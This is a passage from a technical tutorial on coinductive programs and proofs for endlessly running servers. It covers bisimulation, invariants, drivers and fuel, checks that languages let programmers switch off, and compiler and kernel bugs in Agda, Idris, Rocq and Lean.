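A fair scheduler may also lose requests. The simplest one alternates between A and B, and since both streams advance at every step, it drops every other request from each. The type guarantees infinitely many As and infinitely many Bs, but not that any particular request is among them. Cave and colleagues point out that a client could notice the omission and send its request again. The scheduler could store the waiting requests instead, but then its memory use would grow without limit.

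### At most five calls, then a reply

For the request server, an ordinary counter gives a stronger promise than "eventually" and needs no temporal types. The server tries the tool at most five times and then reports failure:

```
serve = Do Read (\req -> try 5 req)

try 0       req = Do (Reply failure) (\ok -> serve)
try (n + 1) req = Do (Call (query req)) (\res ->
                    case res of
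                      Found ans -> Do (Reply ans) (\ok -> serve)
                      Failed    -> try n req)
```

If the tool always fails, the server issues `Read`, five `Call`s and `Reply failure`, then reads the next request. Lively RaTT's `timeout` function works the same way. It takes a number n and an event that may never occur, and returns an event that must occur, which delivers either the expected value or a notice that n steps have passed.

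The guardedness check would accept this server without the counter too. To make the compiler enforce the limit, the programmer can put the number of remaining calls into the state that decides which commands are legal:

```
data Phase = Idle | Owing Nat

data Command : Phase -> Type where
  Read  : Command Idle
  Call  : Query  -> Command (Owing (n + 1))
  Reply : Answer -> Command (Owing n)

next Idle            Read      req = Owing 5
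next (Owing (n + 1)) (Call q)  res = Owing n
next (Owing n)       (Reply a) ok  = Idle
```

After `Read`, the server owes a reply and has five calls left. Each `Call` uses one. In the phase `Owing 0`, the only legal command is `Reply`, and the program must issue it because it is productive. So every program of type `Server Idle` replies after at most five calls, provided that the tool and the system around the server respond. A reviewer can rely on this without reading the code of `try`.

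The limit also makes it possible to calculate a waiting time. Suppose the driver returns `Failed` whenever a call has taken 30 seconds. The calls then take at most 5 × 30 = 150 seconds. The client's total wait also depends on several other things:

- The server computes something before the first call, after each failed call and before the reply. If `query` is slow, this work can take longer than all the calls together.
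- The driver needs time to notice an expired limit and to deliver the reply. Other programs on the same machine, or a pause to clean up memory, can delay both.
- The request may have to queue, because the server handles one request at a time. With ten requests ahead of it and a tool that never responds, the calls alone take 11 × 150 = 1,650 seconds, or 27.5 minutes.
- The server doesn't read its next request until it has the acknowledgement of its last reply. If one client's connection stalls at that point, everybody behind it waits, so `Reply` needs a time limit as well.

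The queue can exhaust memory too. At 150 seconds per request, the server handles 24 requests an hour. If one arrives every minute, the queue grows by 36 an hour for as long as the tool is down. The program around the server therefore has to limit the queue and reject new requests immediately when it is full, for example with a "busy" reply.

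## Proving properties of an endless run

A server can reply to every request on time and still send one client an answer meant for another. The productivity check accepts such a server because it tests only whether the next command arrives. Ruling out this fault requires a proof about the commands themselves.

Most claims about an endless run have the form "the program never does X". Logicians call these safety properties. A violation can show up in a finite log, but no finite log can rule out a later one. In a coinductive proof, checking one arbitrary step is enough to cover the whole run.

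### When two streams agree forever

The simplest claim about endless programs is that two of them produce the same output. The proof needs a relation between streams with a particular property:

> A relation R is a bisimulation if, whenever R relates s to t, the heads of s and t are equal and R relates their tails.

Two streams are bisimilar if some bisimulation R relates them. Bisimilar streams agree at every position, because their heads are equal and R also relates their tails, so their second elements are equal, and so on.

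Take `ones = 1 :: ones` and `map suc zeros`, which adds one to every element of a stream of zeros. To prove them bisimilar, let R relate this one pair of streams and nothing else. Unfolding each stream once gives:

```
ones          = 1     :: ones
map suc zeros = suc 0 :: map suc zeros
```

The heads are equal because `suc 0` is 1. The tails are `ones` and `map suc zeros`, which R relates. That completes the proof.

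One pair is enough here because both streams return to where they started. The earlier proof that `map suc (from n)` equals `from (n + 1)` needed infinitely many pairs, one for each n. R takes some thought to find, after which checking it is routine.

Other codata types have their own definitions of bisimilarity. Two command-response trees are bisimilar if they issue the same command and, for every possible response, continue as bisimilar trees. Soekarman (2025), in *Encoding Finite State Automata in Agda using coinduction*, studies machines that read a word symbol by symbol and then accept or reject it. Two states are bisimilar if they are both accepting or both rejecting, and reading the same symbol always takes them to bisimilar states. Soekarman proves in Agda that bisimilar states accept the same words. Each symbol leads to another bisimilar pair, so the states reached at the end of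 the word are either both accepting or both rejecting.

Interaction trees need more care because of their silent steps, written `Tau`. The library by Xia and colleagues has a strong bisimulation, which matches every `Tau` with another, and a weak one, which ignores finite runs of `Tau`s. The ignored runs must be finite because a proof that could skip `Tau`s forever would never have to compare an event, so `spin` would be bisimilar to every tree.

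### Properties that hold at every step

Suppose we want to state that every element of a stream passes a test P. The natural definition refers to itself:

`Always P s` holds exactly when P holds of the head of s and `Always P` holds of the tail of s.

More than one property fits this equation. One is the property that no stream has, because it makes both sides always false. This property is useless, but it is the smallest that fits, so an inductive definition picks it. A coinductive predicate is the largest property that satisfies its own one-step rule.

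Choosing the largest property as the definition of `Always P` also gives a method of proof. A property Inv is called an invariant if every stream with Inv has a head that passes P and a tail that also has Inv. Every stream with Inv then satisfies `Always P`, because `Always P` includes every invariant.

For example, to prove that every element of `from 1` is positive, let Inv be "the stream is `from n` for some n ≥ 1". The head is n, which is positive, and the tail is `from (n + 1)`, which also satisfies Inv. The weaker property "the head is positive" is true of `from 1` but doesn't work as an invariant, because a stream can have it when its tail doesn't, as in 1, 0, 0, ….

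*Modelling Cyclic Structures in Agda* (Diacicov, 2025) defines "always" as a record with two fields, one for the present and one for the future. The thesis proves the matching rule that if, at every step, P implies P at the next step, then P holding now implies that P always holds. It also models the Towers of Hanoi puzzle as a stream of positions and proves that the number of disks never changes. "Eventually" had to be defined as data instead, for the reasons given in the previous section.

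### No reply without a request

The plain type `Server` allows a program to reply before it has read anything. The version with phases excludes this through its types, but a proof can establish the same fact for a program that already exists. With names for its stages, the request server is:

```
serve             = Do Read                      (\req -> afterRead req)
afterRead req     = Do (Call (query req))        (\res -> afterCall req res)
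afterCall req res = Do (Reply (answer req res))  (\ok  -> serve)
```

The property needs some memory of the past. Let the phase be `Owing` if the server has read a request since its last reply, and `Idle` otherwise. `Safe` is then the largest relation between phases and programs that obeys these rules:

| Next command | Legal in phase | What must hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `Read` | either | for every request, the rest is safe in `Owing` |
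| `Call` | either | for every result, the rest is safe in the same phase |
| `Reply` | `Owing` only | the rest is safe in `Idle` |

The theorem is `Safe Idle serve`. As the invariant, take the following pairs, for all requests `req` and results `res`:

- `Idle` with `serve`
- `Owing` with `afterRead req`
- `Owing` with `afterCall req res`.

Now check the command that each program issues:

- `serve` issues `Read`, which is legal. Whatever request arrives, the phase becomes `Owing` and the rest is `afterRead req`, which is in the invariant.
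- `afterRead req` issues `Call`. The phase stays `Owing`, and the rest is `afterCall req res`, which is in the invariant.
- `afterCall req res` issues `Reply`. This is legal because the phase is `Owing`. The phase becomes `Idle` and the rest is `serve`, which is in the invariant.

By coinduction, `serve` is safe in `Idle`. It never replies before its first `Read` or twice without a `Read` in between. A server that did reply twice this way would issue its second `Reply` in `Idle`, so no invariant could include it.

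A small change also rules out sending a client the wrong answer. The phase becomes `Owing req`, which records the request, and `Reply a` is legal only if `a` is a correct answer to `req`. The proof has the same three cases, but the `Reply` case now also needs a proof that `answer req res` is correct, which is an ordinary theorem about a terminating function.

`Safe` holds for some useless servers. The server that retries a failing tool forever is safe because it never issues a `Reply`. If silent steps are allowed, a server that reads one request and then continues as `spin` is also safe.

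### When the checker rejects a finished proof

Coinductive proofs in Rocq and Agda must also pass the guardedness check. Rocq's command `cofix` starts such a proof by adding the statement itself to the list of hypotheses. The user may apply this hypothesis only after taking a step, but Rocq doesn't enforce this until the final command `Qed`, when it checks the whole proof. A user who applies the hypothesis immediately sees a message that no goals remain, then gets an error at `Qed`. The rejected proof has the same form as `loop = loop`.

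Correct arguments can fail in the same way. Suppose `nats` satisfies `nats = 0 :: map suc nats`, and we want to prove that it is bisimilar to `from 0`. Both heads are 0. The tails are `map suc nats` and `from 1`, and a mathematician would connect them like this, with `~` for "is bisimilar to":

```
map suc nats  ~  map suc (from 0)  ~  from 1
```

The left half applies `map suc` to both sides of the hypothesis `nats ~ from 0`. The right half is the lemma proved earlier. The argument is sound, but Rocq rejects it at `Qed` because the hypothesis is used inside a lemma about `map suc` and inside transitivity, which already caused trouble for Danielsson's proofs in Agda. In a long proof, an automatic search may have inserted the hypothesis, and the user then has to find where.

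Rocq can't allow every lemma in that position. Let s be 0, 0, 0, … and t be 0, 1, 1, …, and suppose we want to prove s ~ t. The heads are equal, so we only need to prove that the tails are bisimilar. A lemma that takes the tail of both sides would derive this from the hypothesis s ~ t. If Rocq accepted this proof, any two streams with equal heads could be proved bisimilar.

Chung-Kil Hur and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2013, parameterised coinduction, which the Rocq library Paco provides. It turns the restriction on the hypothesis into part of the statement. Write F(X) for the set of states that pass one step of a predicate's rule, provided the step leads into X. The coinductive predicate is the largest X with X = F(X). For a set of hypotheses H, let G(H) be the largest X with X = F(H ∪ X). Three facts follow:

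- G(∅) is the original predicate.
- G(H) = F(H ∪ G(H)), so a proof may use H after one step but not before.
- To prove that a state is in G(H), one may first add that state to H.

For the request server, the proof starts with H empty and adds the pair `Idle` with `serve`. It then follows the server through `Read`, `Call` and `Reply`, checking each command. After the `Reply`, the goal is `Idle` with `serve` again, which is in H. The user doesn't have to list the other pairs in advance. If the user tries to apply the hypothesis too early, Rocq rejects the step immediately, because the hypothesis is about H and the goal is about G(H). The later modality prevents the same mistake in guarded languages.

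The companion extends this method to lemmas like the one about `map suc`. If two streams satisfy one step of the rule for bisimilarity, then applying `map suc` to both gives streams that also satisfy it, with tails related in the same way. `tail` fails this test because the heads of the new streams are the second elements of the old ones, which one step doesn't compare. The companion is the largest collection of operations that pass the test, and a proof may apply any of them to its hypothesis. Rocq (2026) lists a package with this theory and tactics for using it, `rocq-coinduction`, whose version 1.22 appeared on 7 May 2026.

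Weak bisimilarity needs extra caution even with these tools. Every tree t is weakly bisimilar to `Tau t`. If a coinductive proof could use transitivity freely, we could prove any two trees t and u weakly bisimilar by replacing them with `Tau t` and `Tau u`, removing both `Tau`s as the proof's one step, and then applying the coinductive hypothesis that t and u are weakly bisimilar.

Most users can avoid these problems by not writing coinductive proofs themselves. Xia and colleagues call Rocq's support for such proofs notoriously limited and hide them inside their library. The library provides proved equations between interaction trees, which users apply to rewrite one side of a claim into the other.

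### Coinductive predicates in Lean

Lean gained coinductive predicates in version 4.25, released on 14 November 2025. The example in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.25.0* (2025) defines what it means for an infinite chain to start at a. With different names, and with `State` standing for any type, it reads:

```
coinductive Chain (move : State → State → Prop) : State → Prop where
  | link : move a b → Chain move b → Chain move a
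```

The declaration differs from that of an inductive predicate only in its first word, `coinductive`. For a controller, `move a b` could mean that the controller can go from state `a` to state `b`. An infinite chain then starts at `a` if `a` has a successor `b` and an infinite chain starts at `b`. If the first word were `inductive`, the predicate would never hold.

From the declaration, Lean generates a proof principle:

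```
Chain.coinduct :
  (∀ a, pred a → ∃ b, move a b ∧ pred b) →
  ∀ a, pred a → Chain move a
```

Here `pred` is the invariant. The user shows that every state satisfying it has a successor that also satisfies it, and concludes that an infinite chain starts at each such state. To prove that every natural number starts an endless increasing chain, the user can choose an invariant that holds for all natural numbers, with a + 1 as the successor of a.

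*Core support for coinductive predicates* (Różowski, 2025) explains how Lean builds the predicate without changing its kernel. Lean first replaces the self-reference with a parameter. This leaves a non-recursive description of one step, which holds of a when there is a b such that `move a b` and the parameter holds of b. Lean then proves that this description is monotone, meaning that if the parameter holds of more states, so does the result. By a standard theorem, a largest solution therefore exists. In effect, `Chain move a` means that some predicate satisfies the one-step rule and holds of a.

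That definition quantifies over all predicates, including the one it defines. Lean's logic permits this for propositions, and Różowski (2026), in *Coinductive predicates in Lean*, lists it as one of the two foundations of the design. Lean doesn't check these proofs for guardedness, because `Chain.coinduct` is an ordinary theorem. A user who hasn't taken a step can't satisfy the theorem's condition, and discovers this while writing the proof.

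The monotonicity check rejects definitions in which a predicate depends on its own negation. The Lean Language Reference shows this with a failed attempt to define "no infinite chain starts here". The reference also defines equivalence of automata coinductively. In its example, a two-state automaton and a three-state automaton both accept exactly the words made up of the letter a. Proving them equivalent requires an invariant of only three pairs of states.

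Two more theorems in the reference help with programs that must keep running. The first is that an infinite chain starts at a state a if every state reachable from a has a successor. The second relaxes the proof principle to allow several steps between states in the invariant. For a server that returns to its idle state after three commands, the invariant then needs to cover only the idle state.

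Różowski's reasons for supporting predicates but not infinite data were that predicates are often all a proof needs and are much simpler to construct.

### The verified swap server

The request server is a few lines long and runs only in a total language. In *From C to Interaction Trees*, Koh, Li and colleagues (2019) proved a safety property of a server written in C, which has pointers, buffers and no termination check. They describe it as the first verified networked server written in C.

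The server stores one message of fixed length. A client sends a new message and gets the stored one in exchange. If the server starts with `000`, a client that sends `abc` receives `000`, and the next client, sending `xyz`, receives `abc`.

The specification is an interaction tree that serves one client at a time. In each round, it either accepts a connection or picks a connected client, receives a message from it, sends back the message it had stored, and stores the new one. The C program instead runs an endless loop that asks the operating system which connections are ready, then reads or writes whatever bytes it can on each, so it may receive half of one client's message before another client's first byte. For each connection, it keeps a buffer for incoming bytes and another for outgoing bytes, and records whether it is receiving or sending.

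The main theorem connects the two:

> Any sequence of interactions that clients can observe over the network could have come from the one-client-at-a-time specification.

It therefore covers the property proved above for the request server, and more. The server can't reply to a client that hasn't sent a complete message, reply with an invented value, or send out a stored message more times than it received that message.

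Koh and colleagues proved the theorem in two layers, with a second interaction tree between them. This tree, the implementation model, has connections and buffers like the C program but no pointers or memory.

To connect the C code to the model, they used the Verified Software Toolchain, a Rocq framework for proofs about C. Such a proof attaches to each point in the program a description of what memory contains there. Koh and colleagues added an assertion, `ITree(t)`, for the network operations that the program may still perform. A successful call to `recv`, which receives bytes, replaces t with the branch for those bytes. A failed call leaves t as it was, and so does code that doesn't use the network. The invariant of the main loop then has three parts:

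- The linked list in memory holds the same connections as the model.
- The message buffer holds the model's stored message.
- The remaining tree is the model's endless loop, started from those connections and that message.

The proof connecting the model to the specification must account for the network, which may delay bytes and reorder them across connections, but not within a single connection. The specification takes its corresponding step when the server has just accepted a connection, and again when the server has received a complete message and swapped it. This layer of the proof covers every finite number of steps, using step counting instead of coinduction. That is enough for a safety property, since any violation appears after finitely many steps.

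The theorem, however, allows the server to stop at any point. A client can't distinguish a stopped server from a network that drops every packet, so Koh and colleagues allowed both. IronFleet, an earlier method for verifying distributed systems, does prove liveness, but it translates verified programs into C# and relies on both the translation and the C# compiler being correct. The swap server's proof extends to the assembly code because CompCert, a verified compiler, produces that code.

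Koh and colleagues also tested the server, using QuickChick, a Rocq plugin that generates random tests. A test client opened several connections and sent random messages. The tester then searched for a reordering of the observed messages that the specification allows, and reported a counterexample if there was none. These tests found no bugs in the server. To see whether they could have, Koh and colleagues planted 12 typical C mistakes, such as pointer errors and faulty initialisation, and ran the tests 29 times on each:

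| Planted bugs | When the tests caught them |
|---|---|
| 5 | always on the first test |
| 6 | on the second test at the latest |
| 1 (wrong return value from `recv`) | within four tests in three quarters of the runs, after up to nine in the rest |

The last bug sometimes made the server stop replying. The specification allows this, so the tester discarded up to 3,000 such cases and ran for up to five minutes before it found a wrong reply. A server with a bug that always stopped it from replying would have passed both the tests and the proof.

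The proof also depends on axioms that Koh and colleagues wrote for the operating system's network calls and a few C library functions, and on Rocq with some standard axioms. They ran the server on CertiKOS, an operating system with its own correctness proof, but the two proofs use different models of memory and different versions of Rocq. They connected the proofs only for the specification of `recv`, and only in part. CertiKOS had no verified implementation of TCP, the protocol that carries the messages.

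### From servers to processors

Later projects applied interaction trees to compilers and hardware. Xia and colleagues verified a compiler from a small imperative language to a simple assembly language. Their theorem is a weak bisimulation, so it also covers termination. A compiler that turned a terminating program into a silent endless loop would not satisfy it. Kan and Ertel list further uses, including the Jasmin language for cryptographic code, the PureCake verified compiler for a functional language, and models of concurrent memory. Other work connects interaction trees to the Iris framework.

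In May 2026, Kan and Ertel published their own description of RISC-V, in which a processor fetches, decodes and executes instructions in a loop for as long as the computer is on. They backed their definitions of individual instructions with 131 lemmas checked by Rocq. They also generated a simulator from the definitions, and it passed all the standard RISC-V test suites. The tests were essential for finding places where they had misread the official specification. A proof couldn't have revealed these errors, because it would have been based on the same misreading.

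Comparing programs at different levels requires a more flexible bisimulation. A program in LLVM's intermediate language and its RISC-V translation don't perform the same events, since one works with named variables and the other with registers. The user therefore specifies which events, responses and final results correspond. The proof then follows both trees, ignores finite runs of silent steps, and checks that every event has its counterpart.

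Three case studies use the description:

- A piece of LLVM code that accesses an array is equivalent to its RISC-V version.
- A certain reordering of instructions, which lets a processor merge neighbouring ones, is safe in some cases. In others it breaks instructions that compute an address from their own position.
- A hardware design for an arithmetic unit correctly implements all the integer operations that take two registers.

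Kan and Ertel believe the hardware study is the first to verify hardware using interaction trees. All three studies cover small parts of a system, and nobody has yet used the description to verify a whole compiler or processor.

### What newcomers to Agda ran into

In 2025 several bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology tested how well Agda supports such proofs. They compared coinductive records, the recommended style, with sized types and musical coinduction. Musical coinduction is an older notation that marks delayed parts of a value with musical symbols, and Agda's documentation now discourages it.

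The most demanding test was by Stokka (2025), in *Stuck in a (While) Loop*, who modelled the endless runs of a small imperative language. One program was a loop that adds 1 to x forever. Stokka tried to prove that x grows by one every two steps, that the program really produces this run, and that the language is deterministic, so that a program started twice from the same state runs the same way:

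| Style | x keeps growing | Program produces this run | Language is deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical notation | proved | proved | proved |
| Coinductive records | proved | proved | stuck |
| Sized types | proved | proved | proved |

Stokka followed an existing Rocq proof of the determinism theorem, but the attempt using records got stuck at the first auxiliary lemma. Stokka blames Agda's trouble matching types that contain the result of a function, and its guardedness check, which rejects even a harmless use of `id`, the function that returns its argument unchanged.

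Agda's error messages added to the difficulty. When the check fails, Agda highlights every call that could be part of an endless computation, so Stokka commented out code piece by piece to find the cause. Diacicov reports the same problem, and Mangroe (2025), in *Modelling cyclic structures in Agda*, also asks for clearer messages and better documentation.

Stokka found sized types the smoothest of the three styles, after learning them from research papers and the source code of Agda's standard library. Mangroe, who modelled graphs with cycles, succeeded with records and with the musical notation but couldn't get a version with sized types to work. These were short projects by people new to coinduction, and Stokka acknowledges that workarounds may exist. Still, Stokka finished the determinism proof in only two of the styles, and Agda's documentation discourages one while its safe mode excludes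 the other.

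## Running the program and knowing what must be trusted

To run, a codata program needs a driver, the outer loop that performs each command and passes the response back. The guarantees in the previous sections concern the tree, and they hold for the running server only if the driver, the compiler and the machine work correctly.

### The driver, line by line

For the request server, a driver needs only a few lines:

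```
drive : Server -> IO ()
drive (Do c next) = do
  r <- perform c
  drive (next r)
```

`IO` is the language's built-in type for actions in the real world, and the lower-case `do` carries out the lines below it in order. To match the pattern `Do c next`, the machine evaluates the server until it reaches a command. Productivity guarantees that this takes finitely many steps. The next line performs the command and waits for the response `r`. The last line passes `r` to the function `next` to get the rest of the server, then runs that in the same way.

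The real work happens in `perform`:

```
perform : (c : Command) -> IO (Response c)
perform Read      = readFromNetwork
perform (Call q)  = callTool q
perform (Reply a) = sendToClient a
```

Its type ensures that each command gets a response of the right type, so a tool result can't arrive where the server expects a request. The type doesn't ensure that `sendToClient` sends anything.

A total language rejects `drive`. The function calls itself on `next r`, which is codata and need not be smaller than the original server, so the termination check for data fails. The guardedness check also fails, because `IO ()` isn't a codata type and so has no constructor to guard the recursive call. Hancock and Setzer leave this loop outside the language and describe performing an interaction as an "extra-mathematical operation, carried out in a loop".

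### Fuel in Idris

A common solution in Idris is to give the driver a second argument that shrinks. Idris 2's *Data.Fuel* supplies the type for it:

```
data Fuel = Dry | More (Lazy Fuel)

drive : Fuel -> Server -> IO ()
drive Dry      server      = pure ()
drive (More f) (Do c next) = do
  r <- perform c
  drive f (next r)
```

Each command uses one unit of fuel, and the driver stops when there is none left. Idris accepts this version as total. The library function `limit` turns a number into fuel, so `drive (limit 9) serve` performs nine commands, enough for three requests, and then stops.

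A server that should run until somebody switches it off needs endless fuel:

```
covering
forever : Fuel
forever = More forever
```

The library describes `forever` as "fundamentally partial". `Fuel` is data, and `Lazy` only postpones evaluation, so every `Fuel` value should be finite. Marking `forever` as `covering` exempts it from the termination check but still requires it to handle every possible input. `main = drive forever serve` therefore isn't total either. `drive` and `serve` are both total, so the exception is confined to one line of the program.

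The exception matters little in practice. A programmer could replace `forever` with `limit` applied to 10¹⁸, and Idris could then accept the whole program as total. At three commands a second, the fuel would last about ten billion years.

### Testing Setzer's argument for the unchecked driver

Agda programmers leave the driver as it is and tell the compiler not to check it. In ooAgda, Abel and colleagues put the marker `NON_TERMINATING` above their driver, which takes `perform` as an argument and so works for any set of commands. The Agda standard library's *IO.Base* does the same with its driver, `run`, to isolate possible non-termination in one function, according to a comment there. The library also has `forever`, which repeats an action endlessly. Unlike the Idris function of that name, it is ordinary codata and passes the guardedness check. The library's test program *Main.agda* uses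 it to show an "echo" prompt repeatedly.

The marker should be harmless because, as Setzer (2016) explains in *GUIs, Object Based Programming, and Processes in Agda*, the driver is only part of the compilation process. A programmer writes and checks `serve` without the driver and uses it only to compile `serve` into an executable.

The driver is harmless because its result type is a native action. The `NON_TERMINATING` marker alone would not be enough, since under it Agda accepts `bad = bad` at any type, including the type with no values. But Agda has only two operations on native actions, one that returns a value and one that runs two actions in sequence. Neither extracts a result from an action, so no proof can use the driver's supposed result.

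Setzer's slides also contain a use of the marker that the argument doesn't cover. A total function, `reduce`, performs one step of a small stack machine that computes Fibonacci numbers, and `iter` repeats it until it produces a result. `iter` carries the marker and returns an ordinary natural number, so any other function can call it. A server could call a function like this between `Read` and `Reply`, and if the machine never finished, the server would hang without a warning from the compiler. If `iter` returned `Delay Nat` instead, the caller would have to handle that possibility.

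Even in the right place, the driver can be wrong. This one type-checks:

```
drive (Do c next) = do
  perform c
  r <- perform c
  drive (next r)
```

This driver performs every command twice, so the server loses every other request and sends each reply two times. The proof that it never replies twice to one request is still valid for the tree, so somebody has to read the driver as well. This is a small job if the driver is a few lines that a library supplies once and nobody changes. Reviewing `perform` takes more work because it contains the network code and needs another review whenever the server gets a new command.

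A reviewer of a program that uses the standard library should also check its `IO` type. The program `forever (pure tt)`, which repeats an action that only returns a value, passes the guardedness check because sequencing two actions counts as a constructor. Running it produces an endless loop that never interacts with the outside world. The library's type therefore gives the weaker guarantee of a tree with silent steps, whereas every constructor of `Server` holds a command.

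### A total step function inside an ordinary loop

The alternative is to write no codata at all. The total language contains only the step function, and an ordinary loop calls it:

```
loop s = do
  input <- receive
  let (s', output) = step s input
  send output
  loop s'
```

This loop is about as long as the driver and can be written in C or Python. The arrangement also works in Lean, which has no codata types in its kernel. But here the loop itself must avoid delivering a new request while the step function is waiting for a tool result, because no type prevents it.

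Graphical programs often leave the main loop to a library. Setzer's spaceship program creates a window and a button, registers functions to call when the user clicks or the window needs repainting, and ends. The graphics library then runs the loop. The registered functions are command-response trees that may be infinite, so one that never finished could freeze the window.

| Arrangement | What the compiler checks | What people have to review |
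|---|---|---|
| Tree with unchecked driver (Agda) | the next command always arrives; each response has the right type | the driver and `perform` |
| Tree with fuel (Idris) | the same, and that the driver stops if the fuel is finite | the driver, `perform` and the use of `forever` |
| Step function in an ordinary loop | each step ends and handles every input | the whole loop, including the order of inputs and outputs |

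### Time limits and restarts

Some of the remaining assumptions can be enforced while the server runs. The first is that outside calls return. `perform` can stop waiting after a time limit, but only if the response type has a value for that case. `Call` already has one, because a tool result may be `Failed`. The only response to `Reply` is an acknowledgement, so a driver that gives up on a stalled client would have to report an acknowledgement it never received. If the type offers `Sent` and `TimedOut` instead, the compiler requires `serve` to handle both. A timeout doesn't show whether the call took effect. If the tool places an order just after the limit expires, retrying the call places a second order.

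The driver can't interrupt a slow computation between two commands because it is waiting for the result, but a separate process, usually called a watchdog, can. The driver signals the watchdog after every command, and the watchdog kills and restarts the server if the next signal is late. The watchdog has to make an exception for `Read`, since a server without clients may wait for hours. Using a watchdog replaces "finitely many steps" with a deadline. Restarting helps only if the server doesn't take up the same request and stall again.

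Restarting also deals with crashes and power cuts, but the new process begins at `serve` and has lost the request it was working on. In a tree, the responses so far completely determine the rest of the program, so the driver can recover the request by saving each response to disk before using it. After a restart, it feeds the saved responses to `serve` without performing the commands again and arrives at the same point. The request server returns to its starting point after each reply, so the driver can then delete the saved responses. But if the machine fails after sending a reply and before saving the acknowledgement, the driver has no record of whether the client received the reply, and has to risk either sending it twice or not at all.

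Memory can run out even in verified software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The proof shows that decompressing a compressed file of less than one gigabyte gives back the original. A Claude agent ran more than 105 million tests with malformed input. One input was a 156-byte ZIP file whose header listed the content size as several exabytes. The program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The code that reads ZIP headers had no proofs, and it didn't compare the listed size with the size of the file. A driver can refuse oversized input before it reaches the checked program, and the operating system can cap the process's memory so that one server doesn't bring down the others.

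### Trusting the compiler and the checker

The same 156 bytes could also trigger a worse bug in Lean's runtime system, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. For the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. No proof about lean-zip could have ruled this out, because every such proof assumes that the runtime is correct. The tests found no memory faults in the code that Lean had generated from lean-zip itself.

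A compiled program can compute something other than its definition, and a time limit won't detect this. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes such a mismatch in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an enormous position, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. A server that used the function to reveal only part of a stored text could have a correct proof and still send all of it. All stable Lean versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault. The Lean team fixed a related memory problem within hours and the mismatch in five days.

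Trail of Bits used `native_decide`, a command that lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code, to derive a contradiction from the mismatch. Lean records this reliance as an extra axiom, which users can see with `#print axioms`. Proofs without that axiom don't depend on the compiler, but the server still does.

For codata, the compiler also has to preserve laziness. If the compiled code evaluated the tail of `zeros` eagerly, it would never return the first element. Compilers do have bugs this basic. For example, Agda 2.9.0, released in 2026, fixes a bug in the translation to JavaScript that mis-compiled the constructor for lists.

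Its release notes also list 21 consistency issues, several of which allowed a proof of a false statement. One was in the termination checker. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), version 4.32.2 of 28 July fixes a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of `False` accepted. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't share that bug but had a different one. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both.

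### Switches that turn the check off

Every total language lets programmers override its checks, because every check rejects some good programs. The Idris manual gives the example of quicksort, which separately sorts the elements smaller than a pivot `x` and the remaining ones. The compiler can't verify that these lists are shorter than the original, so the programmer can write `assert_smaller old new`, which returns `new` and makes the checker treat it as smaller than `old`.

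The checker believes this even when it is false, as *Notes on Totality Checking*, a chapter of an Idris tutorial, demonstrates. With some names changed, its program is:

```
falsehood : Bits8 -> Void
falsehood n = falsehood (assert_smaller n n)

coerce : a -> b
coerce x = void (falsehood 0)

main : IO ()
main = putStrLn (coerce 0)
```

`Void` is Idris's type without values. `falsehood` calls itself with an unchanged argument, as `loop` does, but Idris accepts it as total because of the assertion that n is smaller than n. The library function `void` turns a value of type `Void` into a value of any type. `coerce` uses it to convert anything into anything, and `main` uses `coerce` to print the number 0 as if it were a string. The program compiles but crashes when it runs. In a server, `coerce` could also supply the proof that an answer is correct, even if the answer is wrong.

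The switches differ in how easily a reviewer can find them:

| Switch | Effect | Visible in code that calls it? | Can it prove a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idris `partial` | no totality check for this function | yes, callers aren't total either | not in total code |
| Idris `assert_smaller`, `assert_total` | the checker accepts the programmer's claim | no | yes |
| Idris `believe_me` | gives a value any type | no | yes |
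| Agda `TERMINATING` | no termination check; the type checker may unfold the function | no | yes |
| Agda `NON_TERMINATING` | no termination check; the function unfolds only when it runs | no | yes |
| Lean `partial` | no termination check; proofs can't unfold the function | no | no |
| Lean `unsafe` | almost no restrictions | yes, callers must be `unsafe` too | not in theorems |
| Lean `implemented_by` | replaces the compiled code of a function | no | not unless a proof runs compiled code |

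Idris 2's *Builtin* lists `assert_total`, `assert_smaller` and `believe_me` as total functions, although it warns that `believe_me` can crash a program "or worse". A server marked `total` may therefore still use them, so a reviewer has to search its source and the libraries it imports. The reviewer should also check that totality is required, because Idris accepts partial functions by default. It requires totality only if the file contains `%default total`, the programmer compiles with `--total`, or the function itself is marked `total`.

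Lean's `partial` can't make the logic unsound, but it weakens the arrangement with a total step function. Rossel (2021), in *Understanding partial*, was surprised that an ordinary function could call a `partial` one without being marked `partial` itself. A step function may therefore look total but hang because it calls a `partial` function. A year later, Gallicchio asked how to find such dependencies and saw no easier way than trying to prove something about the function's behaviour.

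Many uses of `partial` are sensible. The Lean Language Reference gives the example of a function that searches for the next prime number. The search always finishes because there are infinitely many primes, but proving this in Lean would take some effort. The attribute `implemented_by` carries a different risk because it lets a programmer replace slow code with a faster version while proofs still refer to the slow one, and Lean can't prove that the two agree.

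### What Agda's safe mode forbids

Agda can enforce the search for such switches. With the option `--safe`, it rejects any file that uses a feature from a list of those that could lead to a contradiction. Agda's list includes:

- `TERMINATING` and `NON_TERMINATING`
- `postulate`, which assumes a statement without proof
- options that allow unfinished proofs or functions with missing cases
- options that switch off other consistency checks, such as the one that keeps a type from containing itself
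- sized types, because of their known contradiction
- `COMPILE`, which can give a function a different meaning in the compiled program.

A safe file may import only safe files, so the author of a server can't hide an exception in a library.

The driver breaks at least three of these rules. It needs the marker, relies on postulated native actions, and uses `COMPILE` to connect those actions to Haskell's. An Agda server therefore needs at least two files. The safe one contains the types `Command` and `Server`, the program `serve` and any proofs about it. The other contains `perform`, the driver and `main`. The types can't share a file with the driver. A server written with the standard library's `IO` type, for example, can't be in a safe file, because the file that defines `IO` also contains `run`.

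With this division, a reviewer can rely on Agda to check termination and productivity in the first file, and read the second file line by line. The reviewer should also note the version of Agda, since 2.8.0 had a bug that allowed postulates in safe mode.

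## Judging AI-written programs that must keep running

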